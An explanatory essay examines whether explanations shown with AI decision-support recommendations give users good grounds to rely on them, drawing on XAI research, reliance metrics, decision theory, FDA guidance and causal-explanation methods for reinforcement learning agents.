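# Explanations of AI Recommendations and Whether They Justify Relying on Them

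## AI recommendations, explanations and reliance

An AI decision-support system is software that recommends a judgment or an action and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors use such systems in breast cancer screening, and lenders use them when deciding on loans. Many of these systems also display a reason for the recommendation. The field of explainable AI grew up around the hope that these reasons would help people tell good advice from bad. Experiments can measure how often they do. Whether a displayed reason gives the user good grounds to follow the advice is a separate and partly philosophical question.

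Suppose an army officer has to get a convoy of thirty supply trucks to a depot before dark, and two roads lead there. Military planners would call each route a "course of action", their term for a candidate plan that a staff compares with others before the commander chooses. A planning aid recommends route A over route B and shows a reason related to the bridge on B. The officer can still send the convoy by route B.

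### What an explanation can contain

That reason can take several forms. The aid may highlight the inputs that counted most, so that the engineers' report on the bridge appears in dark red and the weather forecast in pale pink. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this kind of highlighting with a program that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, marking the words that contributed to the program's classification. The aid may instead retrieve similar past cases, such as three earlier convoys of the same weight, two of which turned back at B. Or it may lay out a causal chain. For example, the loaded trucks weigh thirty tonnes and the bridge bears only twenty, so a convoy on B would have to detour to a ford and would arrive after dark.

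A contrastive explanation answers the question "why A instead of B?". The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls the rejected alternative the "foil" and points out that even "why this plan?" has an implicit foil, which is every other plan. It says a good answer lets the user verify either that the planning method would not have produced the foil or that the foil is no better than the proposed plan, by cost or some other standard. In the procedure described in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user's question is turned into a constraint and added to the problem, which the planner then solves again. The user compares the two plans and asks another question if still unsatisfied.

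The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, a few sentences of ordinary language that now usually come from a language model. Part of the difficulty with rationales is that they read well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier experiments that people tend to believe plausible long-form explanations without checking closely whether they are accurate or even consistent. How researchers produce rationales also matters. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the experimenters gave ChatGPT a review with the label "genuine" or "deceptive" and asked it to explain the label in under 50 words. ChatGPT was therefore arguing for a verdict that was already fixed. Its argument may be good, but nothing in the procedure makes it a report of how a classifier reached that verdict.

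Explanations of every form can concern either the system or the plan. A system explanation, such as "The model weighted the bridge report most," describes what caused the software to give its recommendation. "The bridge on B cannot bear the load" is a plan explanation because it gives a reason the recommended action should work. One can check the system explanation by running the aid again with the bridge report removed or altered to see whether the recommendation changes, and check the plan explanation by sending an engineer to inspect the bridge.

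Either statement can be true while the other is false. If the report is a year old and a repair crew has since strengthened the bridge, the aid did weight the report most, but the bridge can carry the trucks. Or the bridge may be too weak, but the aid ranked A first only because most convoys in its training data took A. In that case the officer has a good reason to avoid B this time, but no particular reason to expect the aid's later advice to be sound.

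Research on automated planning makes a similar distinction. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) separates algorithm-based explanations, which describe the inner workings of the planner and mostly help the people who build it, from model-based ones, which concern the properties of the plan whatever method found it, and holds that end users mainly want the latter. One reason, given in *Explainable Planning* (2017), is that a planner typically picks an action because it reduces some estimate of the distance to the goal, and users learn nothing from being told that. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an explanation may also address the problem model, meaning the planner's stored description of roads, loads and speeds. A model-based explanation follows from that description, so it is true of the actual roads, loads and speeds only if the description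 is accurate.

### From expert systems to language models

The gap between explaining how a program reached a result and explaining why its steps were reasonable is almost as old as software that explains its output. Expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program Mycin, applied hand-written rules. Because doctors would not take a diagnosis on faith, the developers had the programs display the rules that had led to it. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, objected that such programs could describe their steps in English but could not justify them, because the programmer's reasons were not in the program. The same gap appeared two decades later in Full Spectrum Command, a game in which US Army captains practised commanding a light infantry company, described in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van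 Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). After a mission, the player could replay it, click on any friendly soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's task, organisation, losses or ammunition. The software answered by filling in prepared sentences from a log. It could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" because it stored the order of the steps but not the reason for the order. The developers also removed the explanations of squad and fire-team behaviour, in part because these exposed conduct that did not match Army doctrine.

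Machine learning then made even the first sort of answer hard to give, because a trained network has no list of readable rules to show. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a four-year programme to address this problem. Gunning's programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), listed questions a user would want answered, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?". The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) gave the official motive: autonomous systems would be of limited use if they could not explain their actions to the people using them. Language models can now easily produce the justification that Swartout found missing. One can answer the question about the perimeter at once and in good English, and could do so for almost any plan, but the answer's fluency does not show that it describes the process that chose the plan.

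### Trust and reliance

Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, gave the program's aim as systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. The standard account of appropriate trust comes from an earlier paper, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as an officer following a recommendation. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on what the person intends and on the constraints of the situation. An officer who distrusts the aid may follow it because there are only five minutes left to decide, and one who trusts it may overrule its advice about a bridge after driving over that bridge the day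 before. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Their scores correlated at r = .25 with how often they agreed with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, r = .425, between people's stated willingness to rely on a system and how often they followed it. Squaring these correlations shows that questionnaire answers account for about 6 per cent of the variation in following advice in the first study and 18 per cent in the second. Higher trust scores after an explanation are therefore only weak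 evidence that people followed more advice, and they don't show whether that advice was right.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the navigation system failed. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For a planning aid, the resolution and specificity of trust also matter. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. An officer who trusts the aid on paved roads in dry weather but doubts it after a flood has more specific trust than one who rates it seven out of ten every day.

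Lee and See also sort the information on which people base trust into performance (the aid's track record), process (how the aid works and whether that suits the situation), and purpose (what its designers built it for). A system explanation supplies information about process, but it does not replace the track record, which a user may never have seen.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. How often a person follows advice is a poor indicator of appropriate reliance, as Schoeffer and colleagues show with an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right seven times. A user who follows seven recommendations makes ten correct decisions if those are the seven right ones, but only four if they include all three wrong ones. A user who cannot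 tell right advice from wrong and follows 70 per cent of it has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent.

In general, if the AI is right with probability p and the user follows a share f of its advice regardless of quality, the expected accuracy is fp + (1 − f)(1 − p). For any AI better than a coin toss, this rises with f and reaches p when the user follows all the advice. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore does best by always following it, but then contributes nothing to the decision. Complementary performance, where person and AI together decide better than either would alone, requires some ability to tell when the AI is wrong. This is possible only if the errors follow a pattern, because no explanation will reveal errors that occur at random. If the AI goes wrong after heavy rain because it has no flood data, for example, an officer can learn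 this.

Schemmer and colleagues turned the idea into two ratios. Their procedure has each participant decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again.

- Relative AI reliance: among the cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among the cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

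Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because an unchanged answer in those cases could reflect either the user's own judgment or the AI's advice.

A hypothetical example shows why two numbers are better than one. An officer makes 100 choices between two roads, first alone and then with an AI aid. The officer alone and the aid are each right 70 times, but not on the same cases. The officer does this in two parallel trials with identical first choices. One trial provides only the aid's recommendations, and the other adds explanations. The officer keeps the first choice whenever the aid agrees with it.

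| First choice and advice | Cases | Final choice matches aid, no explanation | Final choice matches aid, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Officer wrong, aid right | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Officer right, aid wrong | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 84 |

Overall agreement with the aid rises from 72 to 84 per cent. Relative AI reliance also rises, from 40 per cent (8/20) to 70 per cent (14/20). But relative self-reliance falls from 80 per cent (16/20) to 50 per cent (10/20), since the officer now gives up a correct first choice in ten cases instead of four. The number of correct final decisions stays at 74 (50 + 8 + 16 before and 50 + 14 + 10 after). The explanations made the officer easier to persuade, and by the same amount whether the aid was right or wrong. Neither agreement nor accuracy alone would reveal this, because the rise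 in agreement looks like a success and the unchanged accuracy looks like no effect.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than highlighted features alone, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, although the confidence intervals ran from almost zero to more than 20 points. Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable result in a study of hotel reviews with 199 participants. Relative AI reliance was 39 per cent with highlighted words and 30 per cent without them, a borderline significant difference (p = .05), while relative self-reliance was 69 against 72 per cent, a difference well within chance. The participants did not reach complementary performance. A single score can hide whether explanations affect the following of right and wrong advice differently.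 In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 points, yet their effect on following the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people. To calculate either ratio, researchers must record each person's answer before they see the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions don't include this step and that people may anchor on their first answer.

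The cases that the two ratios leave out can also be harmful. They include the ten cases in the last row above the total, which an older way of counting, called the traditional view by Raees and Papangelis, treats as over-reliance because the officer ended up following bad advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion, so an officer who favoured the wrong road from the start is less likely to notice that the aid's reason for it is bad.

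## Arguments about when an explanation justifies reliance

Researchers calculate relative AI reliance after they know whether the AI's advice was right, but an officer choosing a road has to decide before knowing. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcomes. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, and an AI predicts that each borrower will probably repay. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, the lender was right to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing distinguished the two beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately by following the AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be correct, given the information available at the time.

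This is closer to what people usually mean by having a good reason to follow advice. It does not specify which information counts or whether that information includes an explanation.

### A tested record

On the simplest view, a record of accuracy is enough to justify reliance. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply this theory to medical AI, arguing that a doctor may rely on a system that has proved accurate in tests, even with no explanation of its output. By the same reasoning, the officer needs to know how often the aid's routes have got convoys through on time, but does not need the sentence about the bridge.

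Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more of the breast made cancer less likely to recur, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Beta-carotene seemed a sensible way to prevent lung cancer, but in a trial among people at high risk, those who took it with retinyl palmitate, a form of vitamin A, developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. In both cases, a trial was a better guide than the causal explanation. Requiring every medical AI to provide explanations for its recommendations could also keep a more accurate system from being used for patients.

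Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70 per cent of the time. With a black box that is right 90 per cent of the time, but which the doctor follows in only half of cases, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time. With an interpretable system that is right 85 per cent of the time, and which the doctor follows in 90 per cent of cases, the figure is 83.5 per cent. This matters to a hospital choosing software, but it shows only that the doctor is more willing to follow the interpretable system, not that the doctor has better grounds for doing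 so.

A more serious difficulty is that a record describes the conditions in which testers compiled it. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but goes wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A photographer who knew only the overall success rate would have no reason to override it. Rich Caruana and colleagues found a more dangerous case, in which a neural network trained on the records of pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This prediction was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved lives. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could go home, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

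In war, conditions change often, partly because the enemy wants them to. A planning aid that performed excellently in exercises is untested against an opponent who has begun to mine the approaches to bridges. An opponent who works out which roads the aid tends to recommend can mine those roads.

A reliabilist can answer that an out-of-date record calls for a new test, and that an explanation generated by the same model deserves no more confidence in unfamiliar conditions than the recommendation does. This seems right for a hospital, which can run a trial, but a commander on the third day of a campaign can't, and has to judge whether today's case resembles the tested ones. An explanation might help with that. If the explanation for rejecting route B is a bridge report, the commander can check the report's date, but this helps only if the aid really rejected the route because of that report.

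### Explanations produced after the fact

Many explanations of neural networks come from a second program. Babic, Gerke and colleagues describe the procedure in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). Engineers train a simple, readable model to reproduce the complex model's predictions, then show users the simple model's reasons. The complex model still makes every prediction. The copy can never be exact, since a readable model that matched the complex one everywhere could replace it. The displayed reasons may therefore differ from the real ones, and the doctor is left with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", the impression of knowing how the system works, along with too much confidence in it. They add that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to work explanations into their own stories.

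Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the second model is completely faithful to the first, then the first was never a black box and needed no explaining. If it isn't, the explanation is either unfaithful or faithful to an unknown degree. They would rather have qualified experts check systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. One of the paper's many authors, Marzyeh Ghassemi, had earlier criticized explanation methods in health care.

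Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing medical AI with drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe and rely on its approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, and on the scrutiny of other experts. Babic and colleagues want the FDA to ask for clinical trials of at least the riskier AI devices, to measure how well they perform when used by the people they are meant for. They also reported that most AI devices on the market at the time had been admitted through a route that required similarity to an existing product but usually did not require a clinical trial. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a tested record is enough to justify reliance, because many products had only a limited record.

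Babic and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues instead that under many conditions people should use only models they can read directly, such as a weighted sum or a short tree of rules. They agree with her about some decisions. They would give up some accuracy in software that ranks patients for a limited number of dialysis machines, so that everyone can see the rules. For detecting an irregular heartbeat, they would use the more accurate black box.

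An explanation can be incomplete and still be true in the respect that matters, so the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. "The aid ranked B lower because of the bridge report" omits nearly everything about the ranking, but anyone can test it by running the aid without the report. Babic and colleagues themselves recommend letting users request outputs for varied inputs, which amounts to the same test.

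Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, deny that users need an account of the model's internals. They argue that people defer to a system much as they defer to a human expert, and should get what experts ordinarily supply: reasons, counterfactuals (which changes in the facts would have changed the answer) and a statement of confidence. On this view, a chart of how much each input counted serves people poorly because few can work out from it how sure the system is, whereas they can use a statement such as "The model is 90 per cent confident".

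Human experts' reasons carry weight partly because listeners have some idea how often those experts are right when they sound sure. A displayed confidence of 90 per cent is evidence only if the system is right about nine times in ten when it displays that figure. Similarly, a fluent reason is evidence only if the system tends to give worse reasons for its wrong recommendations. The critics are therefore right to the extent that explanations need a track record too. Testing whether language models' rationales are faithful is one way to build that record.

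### Explanations that let the user check the answer

Fok and Weld think faithfulness hardly matters to someone making a single decision. Their main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether the AI found the path by careful search or by luck, or drew it only after deciding on its answer. The person can accept the valid paths and solve only the mazes where the AI failed, so the two together can do better than either alone, even when the AI is the weaker solver.

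For a large class of problems in computer science, finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. Most tasks in experiments on AI advice are not like this. Fok and Weld contrast two uses of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trustworthy encyclopaedia that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects does not confirm that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

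Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. In all five where they judged that it did, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, when the studies' results were already known.

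A variation on the maze, in which the AI must say which of three exits is nearest, is closer to military planning. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is open but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. An officer comparing courses of action has the same problem. It may be easy to confirm that a convoy on route A would reach the depot at 17:40, but this gives no reason to prefer A until the aid also shows when a convoy on route B would arrive. Even then, the officer has to trust that the aid has shown the fastest version of B. If the aid used a needlessly slow version, the comparison could wrongly favor A even though every detail the officer could check was correct.

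Fok and Weld accept the objection that few important decisions resemble mazes. No explanation can let a user verify a prediction that someone will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Similarly, an engineer can confirm that the bridge on route B will not bear the trucks, but nobody can confirm that the enemy will leave route A alone this afternoon. Fok and Weld also describe two ways that looking for flaws in an explanation can mislead the user. The AI may give a credible reason for a bad answer, so the user notices nothing wrong, or a bad reason for a good answer, so the user rejects the answer.

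They reply that verification can be partial, and that an explanation can help by making checks easier. A drawing that showed 90 per cent of the path would probably still be useful. An officer who has confirmed the state of the bridge has ruled out one way the recommendation could be wrong, though the officer is still uncertain about the enemy.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, raise a different objection, that a message may improve decisions without verifying anything. For example, a note that the aid performs badly after heavy rain doesn't show whether route A is open, but it gives an officer who has just driven along a swollen river good reason to prefer personal observation to the aid's advice.

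### Explanations that change the decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore judge an explanation by a different standard, the improvement in decisions that it makes possible. They borrow the method from decision theory. A decision problem has a set of actions a, a set of possible states of the world s, and a score u(a, s) for taking each action in each state. A signal v is anything the person learns before choosing. The best average score anyone could reach with the signal is

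R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ],

which means: for each signal, take the action with the highest expected score, then average over all the signals that might arrive. Subtracting the best score available without the signal gives the signal's value.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. The biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of disease is above 50 per cent. An explanation that raises the doctor's estimate from 60 to 90 per cent does not change the decision, so by this measure it has no value for that patient.

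They also prove that an explanation gives no benefit to an ideal reasoner who has all the inputs, sees the recommendation, and knows how both relate to the truth. Software computes the explanation from the inputs and the recommendation, so the explanation can only rearrange or discard what they contain. Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, as everyone does. For example, an officer with five minutes to read 400 pages of reports gains a good deal from seeing the right page highlighted. The result also assumes that the person has the inputs. If the aid has processed a bridge report that the officer never received, the officer learns something new from an explanation that mentions it.

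An example shows how much an explanation must achieve before it should change anyone's behaviour. Suppose an aid chooses among many routes and picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. An officer working alone picks the right one 60 per cent of the time, regardless of how convincing the aid's explanation is. With aid X, the officer finds the explanation convincing for 95 per cent of right recommendations and 90 per cent of wrong ones. With aid Y, the rates are 90 and 30 per cent.

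| Over 100 decisions | Aid X | Aid Y |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation, aid right | 76 | 72 |
| Convincing explanation, aid wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Chance the aid is right if convincing | 81% | 92% |
| Unconvincing explanation, aid right | 4 | 8 |
| Unconvincing explanation, aid wrong | 2 | 14 |
| Chance the aid is right if unconvincing | 67% | 36% |
| Correct decisions if the officer always follows | 80 | 80 |
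| Correct decisions if the officer follows only convincing explanations | 79.6 | 85.2 |

A convincing explanation from aid X raises the chance that the advice is right only from 80 to 81 per cent. An unconvincing one lowers it to 67 per cent, but the officer choosing alone would be right only 60 per cent of the time. The officer therefore does best to follow every recommendation, and gains nothing from reading the explanations. With aid Y, an unconvincing explanation lowers the chance to 36 per cent, so the officer should then choose the route alone. This gets 85.2 decisions in 100 right, 72 by following the aid and 13.2 (60 per cent of 22) by overriding it. Aid Y is more useful even though its explanations convince in only 78 cases out of 100, against 94 for aid X.

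Overriding the aid after an unconvincing explanation improves accuracy when the chance that the aid is right falls below the officer's own accuracy. With these figures, that happens when unconvincing explanations are more than 2.7 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. They are twice as common for aid X (10 against 5 per cent) and seven times as common for aid Y (70 against 10 per cent). The threshold depends on the officer's accuracy. An officer who was right 70 per cent of the time alone would have reason to override aid X when its explanation was unconvincing, but would gain very little, going from 80 to 80.2 correct decisions per 100.

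*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a scale for such results. The bottom is the score from always going with the person or always with the AI, whichever is better, which is 80 in this example. The top is the best score anyone could reach with the information available, which for aid Y is 85.2 if the officer has only the explanations to go on. The paper distinguishes two reasons for falling short of the top. One is following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other, called discrimination loss, is following it on the wrong occasions. An officer who followed aid Y in 78 cases out of 100, picked without regard to the explanations, would make about 76 correct decisions. The careful officer follows it just as often but makes about nine more correct decisions.

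The scale also guards against misleading gains. Suppose an officer has been following aid X only half the time, at random, and gets 70 decisions right. Persuasive explanations then lead the officer to follow all of the aid's advice, and the score rises to 80. An experiment would record a ten-point gain from the explanations, even though they barely differ between right and wrong advice and a notice on the screen reading "right 80 per cent of the time" could have had the same effect. Schoeffer and colleagues warn about gains of this kind.

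Judging explanations only by their effect on decisions leaves out other reasons for wanting them. In the dialysis example, patients have a claim to know the rules even if knowing them changes no decision. An inspector may want an explanation to find a fault in the model, and a trainee may want one to learn. Guo, Ustun and Hullman restrict their method to tasks with a definable true state, which makes it harder to apply to war than to biopsies. A commander who sends the convoy by route A never finds out what would have happened on route B, and commanders usually have no agreed score for weighing a late convoy against a lost one. When the score is uncertain, a partial remedy is to repeat the calculation over a family of scoring rules and see whether one explanation does best on all of them. Missing outcomes are harder to make up for, and they are an equal problem for anyone who wants to rely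 on a track record.

### The independent-review test in US law

US law on medical software contains a version of the argument from checking. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption, in section 360j(o) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, covers software that gives health professionals recommendations based on medical information and does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. The software must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that fails this last condition can still be sold, but the FDA oversees it as a device.

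The FDA set out its current reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued in January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how they built the algorithm and on what data, and report the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about each patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Much of what the FDA wants professionals to review is the software's track record, including how it performed in tests and whether the test patients resembled their own.

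In one of its examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it identifies the practice guidelines it applies and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. In another, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails because its makers don't adequately disclose which facts it takes from the patient's record, how the cases were distributed across sites and groups of patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

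Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's independent-review condition, however good its explanations are. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a device. Earlier guidance placed this limit under the condition about supporting a professional's judgment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes the move and criticizes the FDA for still not saying when a decision counts as time-critical. If the FDA's reasoning is sound, it also applies outside medicine. An officer with five minutes to choose a road is no better able to review the basis of a recommendation than a doctor facing a possible stroke.

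The legal test concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A developer can meet it without showing that doctors actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that those who do catch more errors. The FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases.

### Questions for evidence

Whether explanations justify reliance in practice depends on facts that these arguments cannot establish, such as whether the explanation is faithful or, if it isn't, whether the user can check it against the world. An explanation that is neither faithful nor checkable gives the user no more reason to rely on the system than its track record already did.

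Another question is whether explanations differ enough between right and wrong advice to affect whether someone should rely on it. Aid X's explanations do differ, but by too little, so the officer should still ignore them.

The last is whether users can tell convincing explanations from unconvincing ones. Suppose aid Y's explanations keep their 90 and 30 per cent rates, but the officer misjudges one in four of each kind. The officer will then doubt 24 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones. The aid is right in 67 per cent of those cases, which is better than the officer's own 60, so the officer again does best by following every recommendation.

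## How planning systems produce causal explanations

Whether an explanation is faithful depends first on how the software produces it, which differs between classical planners and reinforcement learning agents. A classical planner works from a written model of the task, which lists the possible actions and what each one requires, changes and costs. Its explanations can come directly from that model. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, usually in a game or simulator. The result is a neural network that maps each situation to an action. The network contains no list of reasons, so researchers build a separate, readable model and take the explanations from that.

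### Action influence models

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built a model of this kind for an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. The agent has four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack). Nine numbers describe its situation, including how many workers, depots, barracks and fighting units it has.

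The method starts with a person drawing a graph by hand. Arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects, and each arrow is labelled with an action. For example, depots and barracks affect the number of units only when the agent trains marines, and the number of units affects how many enemy units and buildings are destroyed only when the agent attacks. The last variables in the graph are the ones that earn reward, and they represent the agent's goals.

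While the agent trains, the software records each situation, the action taken and the situation that followed. It then uses regression on these records to fit an equation to each step in the graph. For example, one equation estimates the number of depots after the agent builds a depot, given the number of workers.

To answer "why this action?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the goal. A long chain would overwhelm the user, so the software reports only the variable that the action changes directly and the variables just before the goal. To answer "why not that action?", it traces a second chain for the rejected action and uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which that action would have been better. It then reports only the differences between the two chains.

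Suppose the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units. It builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. According to the equations, barracks would be the better choice if there were three depots and nothing else changed. A template turns the difference between one depot and three into a sentence to the effect that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The sentence omits both numbers, so the user learns that the agent has too few depots but not how many more it would need.

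Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each variable, the program compared the current value with the value the equation gave, then predicted the action attached to the variable with the largest gap. This assumes that a good agent makes the most needed correction first. Across six games and control tasks, accuracy ranged from about 57 per cent, for a simulated two-legged walker, to 95 per cent, for StarCraft. The walker's actions are continuous, which the method cannot handle accurately.

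These are plan explanations. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations describe how the game works, not how the agent chooses. They show reasons for an action but not what led the agent to take it. The method would produce explanations of the same form for an agent that chose among the four actions at random, because every action lies on some path to the goal. The 95 per cent in StarCraft shows that the agent usually does what the equations favour, which is only indirect evidence about its reasons. Even as plan explanations, the answers are no more accurate than the hand-drawn graph they are based on.

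The follow-up paper's remedy is to train a small decision tree to imitate the agent, using records of what the agent did in each situation. The tree has only as many end points as there are actions, so that a person can read it. In one StarCraft position, the agent has three barracks and again builds a depot. The tree chooses a depot when there are more than two barracks and no more than five units. If the software lowers the number of barracks to just under two, the tree switches to building barracks. The answer to "why not barracks?" is now that the agent already has three and would have built another if it had two or fewer. The hand-drawn graph is still used to remove any variable in the tree that is not on a causal path from the action to the goal.

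The method can also mention a later action that the present one makes possible, such as attacking after training marines. A second network predicts that action from recorded sequences of play. The idea came from asking people to explain the agent in their own words, because they often mentioned what it would do next.

The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations did in all six tasks, though for the lander the gain was tiny.

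| Task | Best of the equations (% right) | Decision tree (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi journeys | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Two-legged walking | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |

The pole task has only two actions, so random guessing would match the agent's choice about half the time. The tree chooses a different action from the agent in more than a quarter of the lander's moves, and it can hardly give the agent's reason for those. A tree that makes the same choices can still give the wrong reasons. Suppose the convoy aid rejects a bridge whenever the engineers' report is bad, and reports are always bad after rain and never at other times. A tree that rejected bridges after rain would match all the aid's choices but give the wrong reason each time.

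### The Amidar agent

Researchers can separate the effect of the report from that of the rain by changing one and holding the other fixed. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to do this with a game-playing agent. The team came from Charles River Analytics, a US research company, and two universities, and the work was part of DARPA's explainable AI programme. They chose Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores for each new segment while avoiding enemies. They trained the agent by deep Q-learning, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each possible action. The agent learned to finish most or all of the first level, and it seemed to play cleverly. For example, it would walk towards an enemy and turn into a side street at the last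 moment.

The team wanted statements such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried straight on if the enemy had not been there". Their software could not produce sensible ones because the agent did not react consistently to the altered situations. After much debugging, they began to suspect the agent instead of the software. When they ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player to other places, the score dropped sharply every time.

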